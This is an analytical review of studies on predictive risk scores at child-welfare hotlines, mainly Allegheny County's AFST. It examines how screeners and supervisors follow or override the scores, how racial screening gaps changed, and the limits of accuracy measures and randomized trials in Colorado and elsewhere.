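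### A default changes more decisions than a number

Staff changed some of their decisions after Allegheny introduced the score. They screened in 77 percent of referrals whose corrected scores qualified for the mandatory label, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent. Screening patterns had been stable from 2015 until the launch, so the tool is the most likely cause.

Fogliato and colleagues estimated the effect of each extra point on the score separately from the effect of qualifying for the label. The launch barely changed the link between the score and the decision, but it sharply raised the chance of investigation for referrals that qualified for the label. This suggests that staff responded more to the default than to the score. The two effects are hard to separate completely because the labeled referrals also had some of the highest scores. A further check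 also found that staff had started paying more attention to differences among high scores.

The label may also explain part of the contrast with Douglas County, where no score set a default. Workers in both counties treated mid-range scores similarly. Allegheny's staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they had trouble interpreting scores between about 10 and 14, which appear in yellow on the screen, and generally disregarded them. One screener recalled supervisors complaining that "these f***ing yellow reports" were driving them crazy.

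### Do newer workers follow the score more closely?

Workers who screened calls before 2016 learned to judge families without a score, which newer workers never had to do. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested whether this difference affects how closely staff follow the AFST. They studied 28,736 referrals that Allegheny received between December 2016 and December 2019, excluding those where staff had no choice.

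The referrals went to 76 screeners. Eleven were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Sixteen were junior, with at least 300 referrals, all after the launch. The other 49, mostly temporary workers, handled a quarter of the referrals. All three groups received families with similar scores.

Junior workers' decisions followed the score more closely than senior workers' did. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score raised the chance of investigation by 1.1 percentage points if a junior worker took the call and by 0.8 if a senior worker did. From a score of 1 to 20, the chance rose by about 21 percentage points for junior workers and 15 for senior ones. Temporary workers' decisions followed the score about as loosely as senior workers' did.

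In the study, senior workers also screened in more families than junior workers at almost every score. The estimated gap was about 10 points for the lowest scores and 4 points for the highest. Senior workers therefore departed from the score mainly by investigating families with low scores. They did not screen out more high-scoring families, even though a common complaint is that the tool is too harsh on people with long records.

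Senior workers may trust their own judgment more because they learned the job without a score. But supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give complex cases to experienced screeners, which could also explain some of the difference. The study uses the final decision, which the supervisor makes, so it can't show exactly what each screener recommended. Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for which supervisor was responsible. They did not try to judge which group made better decisions.

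Experience made no clear difference to how staff handled the software fault. When the screen showed a score that was too low, the chance of investigation rose by about 14 or 15 percentage points in all three experience groups, excluding referrals with the mandatory label. So newer workers relied on the score a little more, but they could still depart from it when it was wrong.

While the fault was active, staff screened in referrals about Black children at a rate 3.5 percentage points higher than referrals about white children with the same displayed score. However, the fault inflated scores more often for white children, and the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for this.

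They repeated the test with referrals from February to December 2019, after the county had fixed the fault. Among referrals with the same score, the racial gap was 5.5 points. It fell to less than one point, too small to distinguish from zero, when they compared referrals with similar allegations, ages and other characteristics. Senior, junior and temporary workers did not differ in this respect.

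This does not rule out bias, because adjusting for the allegations can hide prejudice in what callers allege. Cheng and Chouldechova also warn that the score may reflect past bias, in which case their method would underestimate the role of race.

Some call screeners told interviewers in 2021 that they consider race to correct for biased reporting. If most screeners had made large corrections, staff would probably have investigated Black families less often than white families with similar scores and allegations. The records from 2016 to 2019 show no such difference. The corrections may have been rare or small, or other workers' bias against Black families may have offset them.

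### How often do supervisors override the default?

Supervisors in Allegheny have often overridden the high-risk default. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff screened out about 34 percent of the referrals with a mandatory label in the tool's first 17 months. Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff screened out 37 percent of 1,494 labeled referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. The figure in the 2022 analysis of the fault is about 23 percent, but it covers all referrals that should have had the label, whether or not staff saw it. In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that supervisors still overrode the high-risk and low-risk defaults "regularly."

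A supervisor may override a score without distrusting it. For example, they may accept that a child is likely to enter foster care but still screen out the referral because another worker recently investigated the same problem.

Some overrides come from doubts about the score. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues about a referral that seemed to have a high score mainly because it included the child's father. He was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode the score. In another case, staff investigated despite a low score because the caller had raised alarming details about a visiting relative whom the score did not account for.

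### Pressure to follow the score

Allegheny's staff may also follow a score they think is wrong. They told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings where the county's analytics team discussed how often workers had overridden the high-risk default. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but workers sensed that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor said someone was checking that staff investigated most high-risk referrals.

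The same problem comes up when a family has a high score but the allegation is minor and the child seems safe. Screeners ask whether they have to recommend an investigation. One worker described helping them think it through because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes followed the score against their better judgment.

Workers must also write a reason for each override. The tool's designers wanted this step to make people stop and think, but workers found it tedious. They could use the same form to report a score that seemed wrong, but they rarely received a useful reply. "It's, like, we are told why we're wrong," one said. Some had stopped giving feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

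These pressures make it harder to correct a high score than a low one. A screener who thinks a score is too low can recommend an investigation without special approval. If the score is high enough to make investigation the default, a supervisor has to justify screening the referral out and may have to defend the decision at the next meeting. The high scores that workers most often call unfair are those of families with long public records, which are also the scores they have the most trouble setting aside.

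Workers may also underestimate how much the score affects them, so their own accounts may make them sound more independent than they are. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. During the same visit, the screener planned to screen out a referral, saw a high score and screened it in instead, saying "I have to recommend it." The score was below the level that would have made screening in the default. The Douglas County recordings have the advantage of not relying on workers' accounts of their own behavior. Even there, though, a caseworker worried that a supervisor would reverse a decision to screen out "because of the score."

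Many workers also used the score in some situations, whatever they thought of it in general. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said it helped when they were unsure or, for one of them, short of time. One supervisor described having "something iffy," seeing a high score and deciding the referral definitely needed an investigation.

The county's own evaluation shows that the high-risk default affects many decisions. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023) found that staff became substantially more likely to screen in high-risk children after the second version of the tool replaced the first in late 2018. At the same time, the chance that an investigation would lead to services fell by 8 percentage points, as one would expect if staff were sending more families for investigation against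 their own judgment. But the chance also fell for abuse referrals, which staff must investigate whatever the score, so other policy changes probably explain at least part of the drop.

Investigators' workload, by contrast, can give workers a reason to screen referrals out. Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor screen out a referral with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening investigators. Investigators had complained to this supervisor about high-scoring referrals that did not seem to need a visit. The supervisor had screened some of these in under pressure and found it hard to explain why to investigators, who are not allowed to see the score.

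## Are workers' decisions more equal than the score's would be?

In Allegheny County, staff using the AFST investigated Black and white children at more equal rates than they would have by following the score alone. Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every high-scoring family. The screening gap (the screen-in rate for Black children minus the rate for white children) was 9 percentage points, compared with 20 under the hypothetical policy.

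The difference remains in corrected data and at other cut-offs. But staff would have reduced the disparity even if they had departed from the score at random, and nobody has shown that the part they removed was unfair.

### Screening in every score of 15 or more

The county has never let the AFST make decisions by itself, so the researchers had to invent a rule that would screen in every referral scoring 15 or more and screen out the rest. They chose 15 because the tool's display changes from medium to high risk at that score, and because roughly as many children would have been investigated under the rule as under staff decisions. Some workers also took a high score as an instruction, including one who said, wrongly, "we absolutely have to screen them in."

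The data cover only referrals where staff had a choice. Each child is counted once per referral, so a report naming four siblings counts four times. The researchers counted a child as Black if the county's records listed Black alone or with another race, and as white only if the records listed white alone.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 26,123 | 21,623 | |
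| Score alone would screen in | 18,536 (71.0%) | 11,013 (50.9%) | 20.0 |
| Staff screened in | 16,133 (61.8%) | 11,420 (52.8%) | 8.9 |

Compared with the rule, staff investigated about 2,400 fewer Black children and 400 more white children.

For the months affected by the software fault, the researchers used the corrected scores instead of the ones workers saw on the screen. A worker who followed an incorrect score may therefore count as having disagreed with the tool.

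### Which disagreements narrowed the gap?

Staff departed from the rule in both directions for both groups. The next table divides all the children in each group by what the rule and the staff would have done.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Both screen in | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Score alone screens in, staff screen out | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Score alone screens out, staff screen in | 13.1% | 19.5% |
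| Both screen out | 15.9% | 29.6% |

Some passages in the paper give 15.9 and 29.6 percent as the shares of children whom staff screened in against the score. Those figures do not fit the paper's totals. Staff screened in 61.8 percent of Black children, which is the sum of 48.6 and 13.1 percent, apart from rounding. Adding 15.9 percent instead of 13.1 percent gives 64.5 percent. The 15.9 and 29.6 percent figures are the shares of children whom both the rule and the staff would have screened out.

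With the right figures, about 5 points of the narrowing came from high-scoring children whom staff screened out, which they did for a larger share of Black children than white children. The other 6 points came from lower-scoring children whom staff decided to investigate, which they did for a larger share of white children.

On both sides of the cut-off, a Black child was somewhat more likely to be investigated than a white child. Among children scoring 15 or more, staff screened out 31 percent of the Black children and 35 percent of the white children. Among those scoring below 15, they screened in 45 percent of the Black children and 40 percent of the white children. These percentages come from the same numbers as above, which might otherwise suggest that staff were more lenient with Black families than the score was.

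The gap still narrowed because the rule puts so many more Black children above the cut-off. Any large set of disagreements will pull the two groups' rates together, even if it has nothing to do with race. If staff reverse a random share q of the rule's decisions, each group's screen-in rate r becomes

new rate = q + (1 − 2q) × r

and the gap shrinks to (1 − 2q) times its original size. Staff disagreed with the rule on 35 percent of Black children and 37 percent of white children. If they had reversed a random third of its decisions, they would have screened in 57 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children. That gap, just under 7 points, is smaller than the one they actually produced.

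*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* showed that when the software fault produced wrong scores, staff decisions followed the families' real records more closely than the displayed scores, so staff were not choosing at random. But the narrower gap by itself is not evidence that they were correcting for race.

Staff investigated Black children more often than white children on both sides of the cut-off. Black children also tended to have higher scores on each side, which could explain the difference, so it is not evidence of prejudice. Among children scoring 15 or more, 52 percent of the Black children and 44 percent of the white children had the mandatory screen-in label. Among those scoring below 15, 69 percent of the Black children and 53 percent of the white children scored at least 10.

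Research on criminal courts has mostly found that human discretion widens racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where the decisions judges made using a risk score were more unequal than both the score's recommendations and judges' earlier decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a bail study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. Allegheny's staff also departed from lower scores more often for Black children, but the racial gap in their decisions was smaller than the AFST's. One possible reason is that the AFST's gap was so wide that almost any kind of frequent disagreement with the score would have reduced it.

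### What changed in the corrected data?

In April 2022, county employees told the researchers that the study's data had problems. The children's ID numbers contained errors, and the county had a better way to identify families with open cases, whom staff do not screen in the usual way. The county sent new files on April 27, and two days later Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

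| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Children, counted once per referral | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Gap under the score alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Gap under staff using the score | 8.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Gap under staff before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy of the score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff using the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main result barely changed. In both versions, the racial gap in staff's decisions was about 11 points smaller than the score's. But in the corrected data, staff screened in fewer white children than the rule would have, rather than more. Their rate was 7 points lower than the rule's for white children and 18 points lower for Black children.

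The corrected data weaken one of the reasons for choosing a cut-off of 15, which was that the rule would investigate about as many families as staff did. In those data, the rule would have investigated 59 percent of the Black and white children combined, while staff investigated 47 percent.

### Does the result depend on the cut-off?

Staff's decisions were more equal than the score's would have been at every cut-off from 10 to 20, though by varying amounts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a cut-off of 15 gives the second-widest gap in that range. In their original data, screening in every score of 10 or more would have produced a gap of 13.8 points, and screening in only the children with the mandatory label would have produced a gap of 14.4.

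In the corrected data, those gaps are 13.9 and 11.7 points, compared with 7.1 for staff. The staff's gap is therefore about 5 points smaller than the score's would have been if the county had investigated only the children with the mandatory label, and about 11 points smaller than the score's at the cut-off the researchers chose. A county that automated its decisions would probably choose a cut-off to match the number of investigations it could carry out, so the smaller figures matter too.

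Cheng and colleagues also quote an older county document with a much smaller gap, in which 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children scored between 15 and 20 through the end of 2017. If that 8-point gap were right, staff would have had almost nothing to narrow. Cheng and colleagues do not reconcile these figures with the corrected data, which show 68 percent and 50 percent. The wider gap is better supported because the county supplied the corrected data itself.

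### Was the score more accurate than the staff?

In the original study, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff were right for 46.5 percent. The researchers counted a decision to screen in as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to screen out as right if neither happened.

The researchers' measure favors the score because the developers trained the AFST's first version to predict placement and re-referral, while workers were mostly trying to judge whether a child was safe. Under this measure, a decision to screen in also counts as a mistake if the investigation prevents a placement or a new report. Conversely, a decision to investigate can look right because the investigation itself led to a placement that would not otherwise have happened.

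A more basic problem is that most children had neither a placement nor an early second report. Even among those scoring 15 or more, only about 27 percent had either one. By the same measure, a county that closed every referral without looking at it would have been right for about 78 percent of children, far more than either the score or the staff.

The same problem affects the results for individual scores. Staff looked more accurate than the rule at every score from 15 up, and less accurate at every score from 1 to 9. At a score of 15, staff were right for 48 percent of children and the rule was right for 17 percent. But the rule screens in every child with a 15, and 83 percent of those children had neither outcome, so staff would have beaten the rule even by screening out some of them at random. At the low scores, the rule screens out every child, which gives it the same built-in advantage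 over staff who screen in a few.

In the corrected data, staff were right for 50.4 percent of children and the score for 48.4 percent, which reversed the earlier ranking. This is probably partly because staff screened in fewer children in those data, and screening out more children tends to improve results on this measure. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion and wrote that they could no longer say which was more accurate, even at predicting the tool's own targets.

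In both the original and the corrected data, the staff's accuracy differed less by race than the score's. The gap between Black and white children was 5.4 points for the staff and 13.5 points for the score in the original data, and 5.8 and 13.6 points in the corrected data.

### Why might staff's decisions be more equal?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that staff narrowed the gap by judging the whole case, correcting for flaws they saw in the score, and making decisions together. The researchers developed these hypotheses from their July 2021 visits to the hotline and did not test whether any of these habits caused the smaller gap.

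The idea that staff judged the whole case fits the records best. Four call screeners and one supervisor said they did not use the AFST's recommendation as a baseline. Workers who start from the allegation and the family's circumstances will sometimes investigate low-scoring families and close referrals about high-scoring ones, whatever the family's race. The records show both kinds of disagreement in both racial groups, which would be enough to narrow the gap.

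The idea that staff corrected for flaws in the score has less support. Most of the workers thought the score was too high for families with long public records and too low for families without them. Because Black families in the county have more system involvement on average, Cheng and colleagues reason that correcting for this would screen out more Black families and screen in more white ones. They base this partly on the mistaken figures of 15.9 and 29.6 percent for how often staff screened in children against the score. Those figures differ by almost 14 percentage points, while the correct ones differ by only about 6.

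The explanation also implies that staff would have rejected high scores more often for Black children, but they did so slightly less often. Staff may still have corrected some scores for system involvement while other judgments had the opposite effect. A better test, which Cheng and colleagues did not run, would compare families with the same score and similar allegations to see whether staff more often screened out those with long jail or benefits records.

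The evidence for shared decisions is mostly indirect. Colleagues may catch one another's prejudices, but it is unclear how many referrals they discussed informally. *Better Together?* offers some outside support from a Colorado field experiment, in which the tool improved equity more when larger teams used it. But the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways.

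### Would any county let the score decide alone?

Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, objected that the comparison described a "hypothetical scenario" very different from how her staff use the tool. She told the Associated Press that Allegheny would never use the AFST by itself, and she doubted that any county would fully automate such decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues also call the comparison "purely theoretical" because the developers never designed the tool to work without people.

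In Colorado, following the score alone would also conflict with the law. *Better Together?* explains that workers there must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency. A long history does not justify an investigation if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The Colorado tool does not use the current allegation, so a rule based only on its score would get both kinds of case wrong.

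Cheng and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that the county did not automate decisions. They were responding to critics who feared that an agency might later do so, perhaps to save money. Stapleton told the reporters that other agencies were considering similar tools and differed in how much they wanted to automate. Dalton conceded that a county could automate decisions, though she thought it made no sense.

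The comparison is also relevant to partial automation, such as Allegheny's high-risk protocol. Cheng and colleagues warn that such rules may discourage useful disagreement. But supervisors often override the protocol, so the imagined policy is a poor guide to its effects.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the county was right to introduce the score, because in 2016 the county was choosing between staff with a score and staff without one. Before the tool, staff screened in 52.5 percent of Black children and 41.2 percent of white children, a gap of 11.3 points in the original data. Their decisions were already more equal than the score's would have been, so they may have kept the later gap small by working much as they had before. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that seeing the score may have led workers to reflect on their own biases, but they do not claim that the AFST caused the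 gap to fall from 11.3 to 9 points. In the corrected data, the gap fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 points.

### Was the disparity that staff removed warranted?

A smaller screening gap moves a county closer to statistical parity, but it can also leave children in danger. If reported Black children are in danger more often than reported white children, some gap is warranted, and a county could close it only by missing more endangered Black children or investigating more safe white ones. Cheng and colleagues say they did not separate warranted from unwarranted disparity.

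In the original data, the answer depends largely on about 5,800 Black children whom the rule would have screened in but staff screened out, and about 4,200 white children whom the rule would have screened out but staff screened in. If most of those Black children were safe, staff spared their families a needless investigation, but if many were in danger, the rates were more equal partly because staff left those children without an investigation they needed.

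Cheng and colleagues also found that racial gaps in false positive rates, true positive rates and precision were, with some exceptions, smaller for staff than for the score. But these comparisons rely on the same recorded placements and reports as the accuracy figures. Random disagreement would also shrink the gaps in true and false positive rates, by the same formula as for screen-in rates.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that some unwarranted disparity remained in staff's decisions while they were using the AFST. They did not estimate the disparity that would result from using the score alone, so we can't tell whether children in equal danger would be treated more equally under the staff's decisions or the score's.

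*Better Together?* comes closer to answering this for another county, because it uses children's later hospital visits to measure harm. For legal and practical reasons, the researchers could not let a tool decide real cases alone, so they estimated limits on how well a score-only policy could have done. Workers who could see the score would probably have done better than the score alone at finding children in danger and avoiding unequal investigation rates. The gains in equity were mainly for Hispanic and low-income children. Black children made up less than 4 percent of the sample, too few to say much about how a score-only policy would treat Black and white families in Allegheny.

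## Does giving workers the score narrow racial gaps?

In Allegheny County, the racial gap in screening narrowed from 11 percentage points to about 8 after hotline staff began to see a score. A randomized trial in Colorado also suggests that scores narrow racial gaps, but it included only 170 Black children. A study of 121 counties suggests that scores may bring more scrutiny to poor families even where Black and Hispanic families get less scrutiny.

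These studies compare workers who have a score with workers who don't, which is the choice an agency faces when considering whether to adopt a tool. This comparison doesn't show whether staff make more equal decisions than the score would alone.

### The first evaluation in Allegheny

The county hired two outside researchers, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, to evaluate the first version of the AFST. They used an interrupted time series, a method that compares results after a change with the trend projected from before it. Their 2019 report covered 17 months of the tool's use. Staff seemed to get better at choosing which referrals to investigate, especially when the children were white, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the study had limited power to detect effects.

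That pattern could narrow a racial gap by itself. If staff start finding endangered white children they used to miss, they will screen in more referrals about white children, and the two groups' rates will move closer together.

### How the screening gap changed after 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues had a much longer record, with 79,725 General Protective Services referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They left out families who already had an open case. In its basic form, their model was

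screened in = β₀ × Black + β₁ × After + β₂ × (Black × After) + controls

"Black" is 1 if the referral names at least one Black child, and "After" is 1 if it arrived after the AFST's launch. The important number is β₂, the change in the racial gap. Staff used the score for families of both races, so there were no unaffected neglect referrals to use as a comparison group. The model can still test whether the launch affected one racial group more than the other.

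| Racial gap in Allegheny, in percentage points | Before the AFST | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, all referrals | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Screening, after adjusting for score, allegation, reporter and children's ages | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Screening, scores of 18 to 20 only, with similar adjustments | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Removal within three months, using abuse referrals as a comparison | 3.5 | −1.7 |

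The scores in the table come from the AFST's latest version, which the researchers applied to referrals going back to 2013. So an older referral's score may differ from the one staff saw.

The largest change was among the highest-scoring families, for whom screening in is usually the default under the high-risk protocol. A default like this can narrow a gap without anyone thinking about race. Suppose staff investigate 70 percent of high-scoring Black families and 60 percent of high-scoring white families. If the default then turns half of the screen-outs in each group into investigations, the rates rise to 85 and 80 percent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. In general, if a default reverses the same share of screen-outs in both groups, the gap shrinks by that share.

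The real default was probably weaker than that, at least at first. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that the screen-in rate for referrals that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 65 to 77 percent. That is equivalent to reversing about a third of the screen-outs, which would remove about 3 of the 9 points in the table, but the estimated drop was 6 points. Either the default grew stronger in later versions, or staff changed their decisions more for high-scoring white families than for high-scoring Black ones.

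The tool may also have reduced differences in racial gaps among individual screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked at 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls both before and after the launch. Several had large racial gaps before the launch, and the gaps varied much less from one screener to another afterward. A screener with only 20 calls can show a large gap by chance, so the most extreme cases may not reflect real habits. Still, the large drop in variation suggests that part of the old gap came from how particular screeners made decisions. Workers interviewed in 2021 mostly attributed the bias to callers and outside agencies instead.

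Only some of the improvement lasted. In year-by-year estimates, the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded. Among high-risk referrals alone, the narrowing lasted through 2019.

### Removals from home

Investigators never see the score, so it can affect removals only by changing which families they investigate. Before the launch, referrals involving Black children were 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. That gap fell by 1.9 points in a simple before-and-after comparison.

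The researchers then used abuse referrals as a control group. Staff must investigate these whatever the score, so the AFST should not have affected them, while a county-wide effort to reduce racial disparities probably would have. The calculation subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (change in the racial gap for neglect referrals) − (change in the racial gap for abuse referrals)

The gap for abuse referrals barely changed, so the estimate was similar, at a drop of 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier gap. This estimate is less certain than the one for screening. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 3.5 points to no drop.

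The 1.7-point change in the removal gap is also surprisingly large. About 9 percent of investigations typically led to a removal, so if the investigations that staff added or dropped had been typical, a 3.3-point change in the screening gap would have changed the removal gap by only about 0.3 points. If the tool caused the whole effect, it must have changed which families of each race staff investigated, as well as how many. Rittenhouse and colleagues think it led staff to investigate more white families at high risk of removal. Some other change that affected neglect cases but not abuse cases could also have contributed.

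### Did the decisions get better?

Because a smaller gap can still leave children worse off, the researchers also counted two kinds of apparent mistake. A false negative was a referral that staff screened out but where the child was removed from home within six months. A false positive was a referral that staff screened in but that led to no removal within six months. In a second version, a false positive was a screened-in referral that led to no confirmed allegation.

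| Share of all neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Screened in, no removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Screened in, no confirmed allegation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

These figures are shares of all referrals, so they are not the error rates used in formal definitions of fairness.

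Every figure fell for both Black and white children. The share of abuse referrals with no removal or no confirmed allegation rose over the same period, so a general trend in the county does not explain the improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the AFST reduced disparities while improving welfare for both groups.

The table is less encouraging about equality. The researchers point out that missed cases fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. In percentage points, though, the rate fell by about 0.3 for both groups, and the gap between them stayed at 1.5. Investigations that led to no removal also fell by almost the same amount for Black and white families, so that gap only narrowed from 5.8 points to 5.6. If the overall screening gap narrowed by 3 points, most of the narrowing must have involved referrals that did end in a removal.

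Results also varied by score. Missed cases fell only among high-scoring referrals, where the default applies. High-scoring families also had more investigations that led to no removal, probably because the default pushes staff to investigate. These investigations became less common among families with low and middle scores.

The researchers also estimated unwarranted disparity, measuring a child's potential for maltreatment by whether the child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. The gap fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to between 6.2 and 7.2, so about 70 percent of it remained. This gap can shrink more than the gap in investigations without a removal because it also covers referrals that ended in a removal. The estimates are ranges because the county does not assign calls to screeners at random.

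All of these checks treat a removal as a sign of real maltreatment, an assumption many hotline workers reject. Rittenhouse and colleagues concede that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the AFST is unlikely to have changed how often investigators get them wrong, so changes over time are still informative.

### Could something else explain the Allegheny results?

In 2014, less than two years before the score's launch, Pennsylvania widened its legal definition of child abuse and required more kinds of professionals to report it. Both changes could have altered the mix of neglect referrals that staff had to judge. If the mix changed differently for Black and white families, the racial gap could have changed even without the score.

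To address this, the researchers adjusted for the type of allegation and the type of reporter. They also checked for a trend in the racial gap before August 2016 and found no consistent one, though the quarterly figures are noisy. The removal analysis that uses abuse referrals starts in 2015, after the amendment, because the county had deleted its older abuse records, and it still shows a drop. The main results also held when the researchers excluded families reported within the previous year, and when they excluded referrals from the county's own child welfare staff.

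Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show a much smaller drop in the gap, from 7.8 points to 7.1. Those figures count children rather than referrals, which gives large families more weight. They also end in May 2018, which makes the smaller drop harder to explain, because Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the gap was smallest soon after the launch.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. They disclose all of this and also report results unfavorable to the tool, such as the rebound in the screening gap and the unwarranted disparity that remains.

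### A randomized trial in Colorado

Random assignment avoids most of these problems, because a new law or a change in management affects both groups equally. *Better Together?* reports a trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The first time a household was reported, a computer randomly decided whether teams could see its children's scores, and that decision applied to any later reports. Teams of about five workers discussed each referral, and no score set a default decision. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

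Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool screened in Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children, while teams with the tool screened in both groups at similar rates. Access to the score reduced the overall screen-in rate for Black children by 13 percentage points, although that estimate is imprecise.

The size of the 60-point gap is doubtful. Teams screened in only about 30 percent of all children, so a gap that large would mean they investigated most of the low-scoring Black children whose scores they could not see. Only 170 children in the trial, or 3.6 percent, were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Siblings usually share a single decision, which leaves even fewer separate cases. The county also had no record of race for 29 percent of the children. The researchers still found a reduction each time they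 defined race or tested the result differently, so the direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than its size.

The trial has better evidence on children's safety because the researchers linked the county's records to hospital visits across the state. Children whose scores were available were later admitted to hospital for injuries 21 percent less often, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Harm, measured by an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. Teams achieved this without investigating more families.

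It is less clear whether harm became more equal. The estimated gaps in harm for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children shrank by 50 to 80 percent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers have since traced to an error in how they used a statistical command. They found no extra harm among low-scoring Black children, whom teams with the tool investigated less often, but the sample was so small that they could easily have missed it.

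The tool seems to have worked differently in Colorado than in Allegheny. When teams could see the score, they did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but their notes were more likely to mention siblings and custody and to use words such as "new" and "prior." The researchers suggest that because the score summarized a family's history, teams could focus on what had changed. Workers who saw a low score for a Black child may have compared that child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, the gap narrowed in Colorado because workers investigated fewer low-scoring Black families, while in Allegheny it narrowed mostly among high-scoring families.

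Vaithianathan and colleagues developed the Colorado tool, and the trial is part of a research program she leads with Putnam-Hornstein, but neither of them wrote the paper.

### The Douglas County trial

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the Douglas County trial and found a slight rise in screen-ins of high-risk referrals. *Better Together?* describes the trial's 2022 results as a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which had too little statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

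The method of assignment added to the problem because Douglas County randomized the teams that met on a given day, not the families. A family reported again could therefore go to a team with the score after an earlier team had decided without it. If half of the teams had the score, there was a seven in eight chance that at least one of them would review a family with three referrals. Over time, few repeatedly reported families remained in a true control group. The trial can show how a team reacts to a score in one meeting, but it is a poor test of whether years of access would change racial gaps in removals.

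### Scores used during investigations

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers far more places, with about a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states, including New York, Illinois and Oklahoma. The counties adopted a risk score between 2016 and 2019. Investigators saw the score while deciding whether to confirm maltreatment, and no county used it at the hotline. In most of the counties, the tool predicted whether the agency would confirm maltreatment again within 12 months, and a supervisor usually reviewed the file if the prediction was above 50 percent.

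Eiermann matched each investigation from the year after a county adopted the score with similar ones from the same county in the year before. He also repeated the analysis without the months closest to the adoption date, and then with a false date one year too early, which should show no effect.

| Change in confirmed maltreatment, in percentage points | Main analysis | Without the months nearest adoption | False adoption date |
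|---|---|---|---|
| All children | −0.8* | −0.8* | +0.2 |
| White | −0.5 | +1.0* | −0.3 |
| Black | −0.8* | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.2* | −1.2* | +1.3* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Agencies confirm maltreatment in about one in five investigations, so a drop of 0.8 percentage points is about 4 percent of the usual rate.

Eiermann's study does not establish that the tools narrowed the gap between Black and white children. Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among Black and Hispanic children but not among white children, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. In the main analysis, the drops for Black and white children differ by only 0.3 points, less than the margin of error. In the second analysis, confirmations did not fall for Black children and rose for white children. The results are most consistent for Hispanic children,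 but their confirmations also changed significantly at the false date, when no change was expected.

The study also found that confirmations rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children at highest risk, who were 2.2 times as likely as those in the lowest tenth to come from families receiving public assistance. Eiermann infers from this that the tools increased state intervention among poor children while reducing it among minorities.

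That inference is indirect, because he did not estimate the effect separately for poor and better-off families. He also could not get the tools' actual scores, so he built his own from a child's age, sex and history of maltreatment reports. The ten estimates by risk level average a rise of about 0.3 points, while the estimate for all children is a drop of 0.8. He matched children separately for each analysis, so the figures need not agree exactly, but the difference in direction is a reason for caution about their size.

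In another study of scores used during investigations, Parker and colleagues (2022) found that the effect varied within one state. After adopting the scores, some counties investigated more families of low socioeconomic status, while disparities shrank in others.

### A county where only morning teams saw the score

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies an unnamed large western county that introduced a hotline score in December 2021. The county's case management system could display the score only at morning meetings, so teams that met in the afternoon worked without it. This created a natural comparison between the two groups. The researchers had about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child on one referral.

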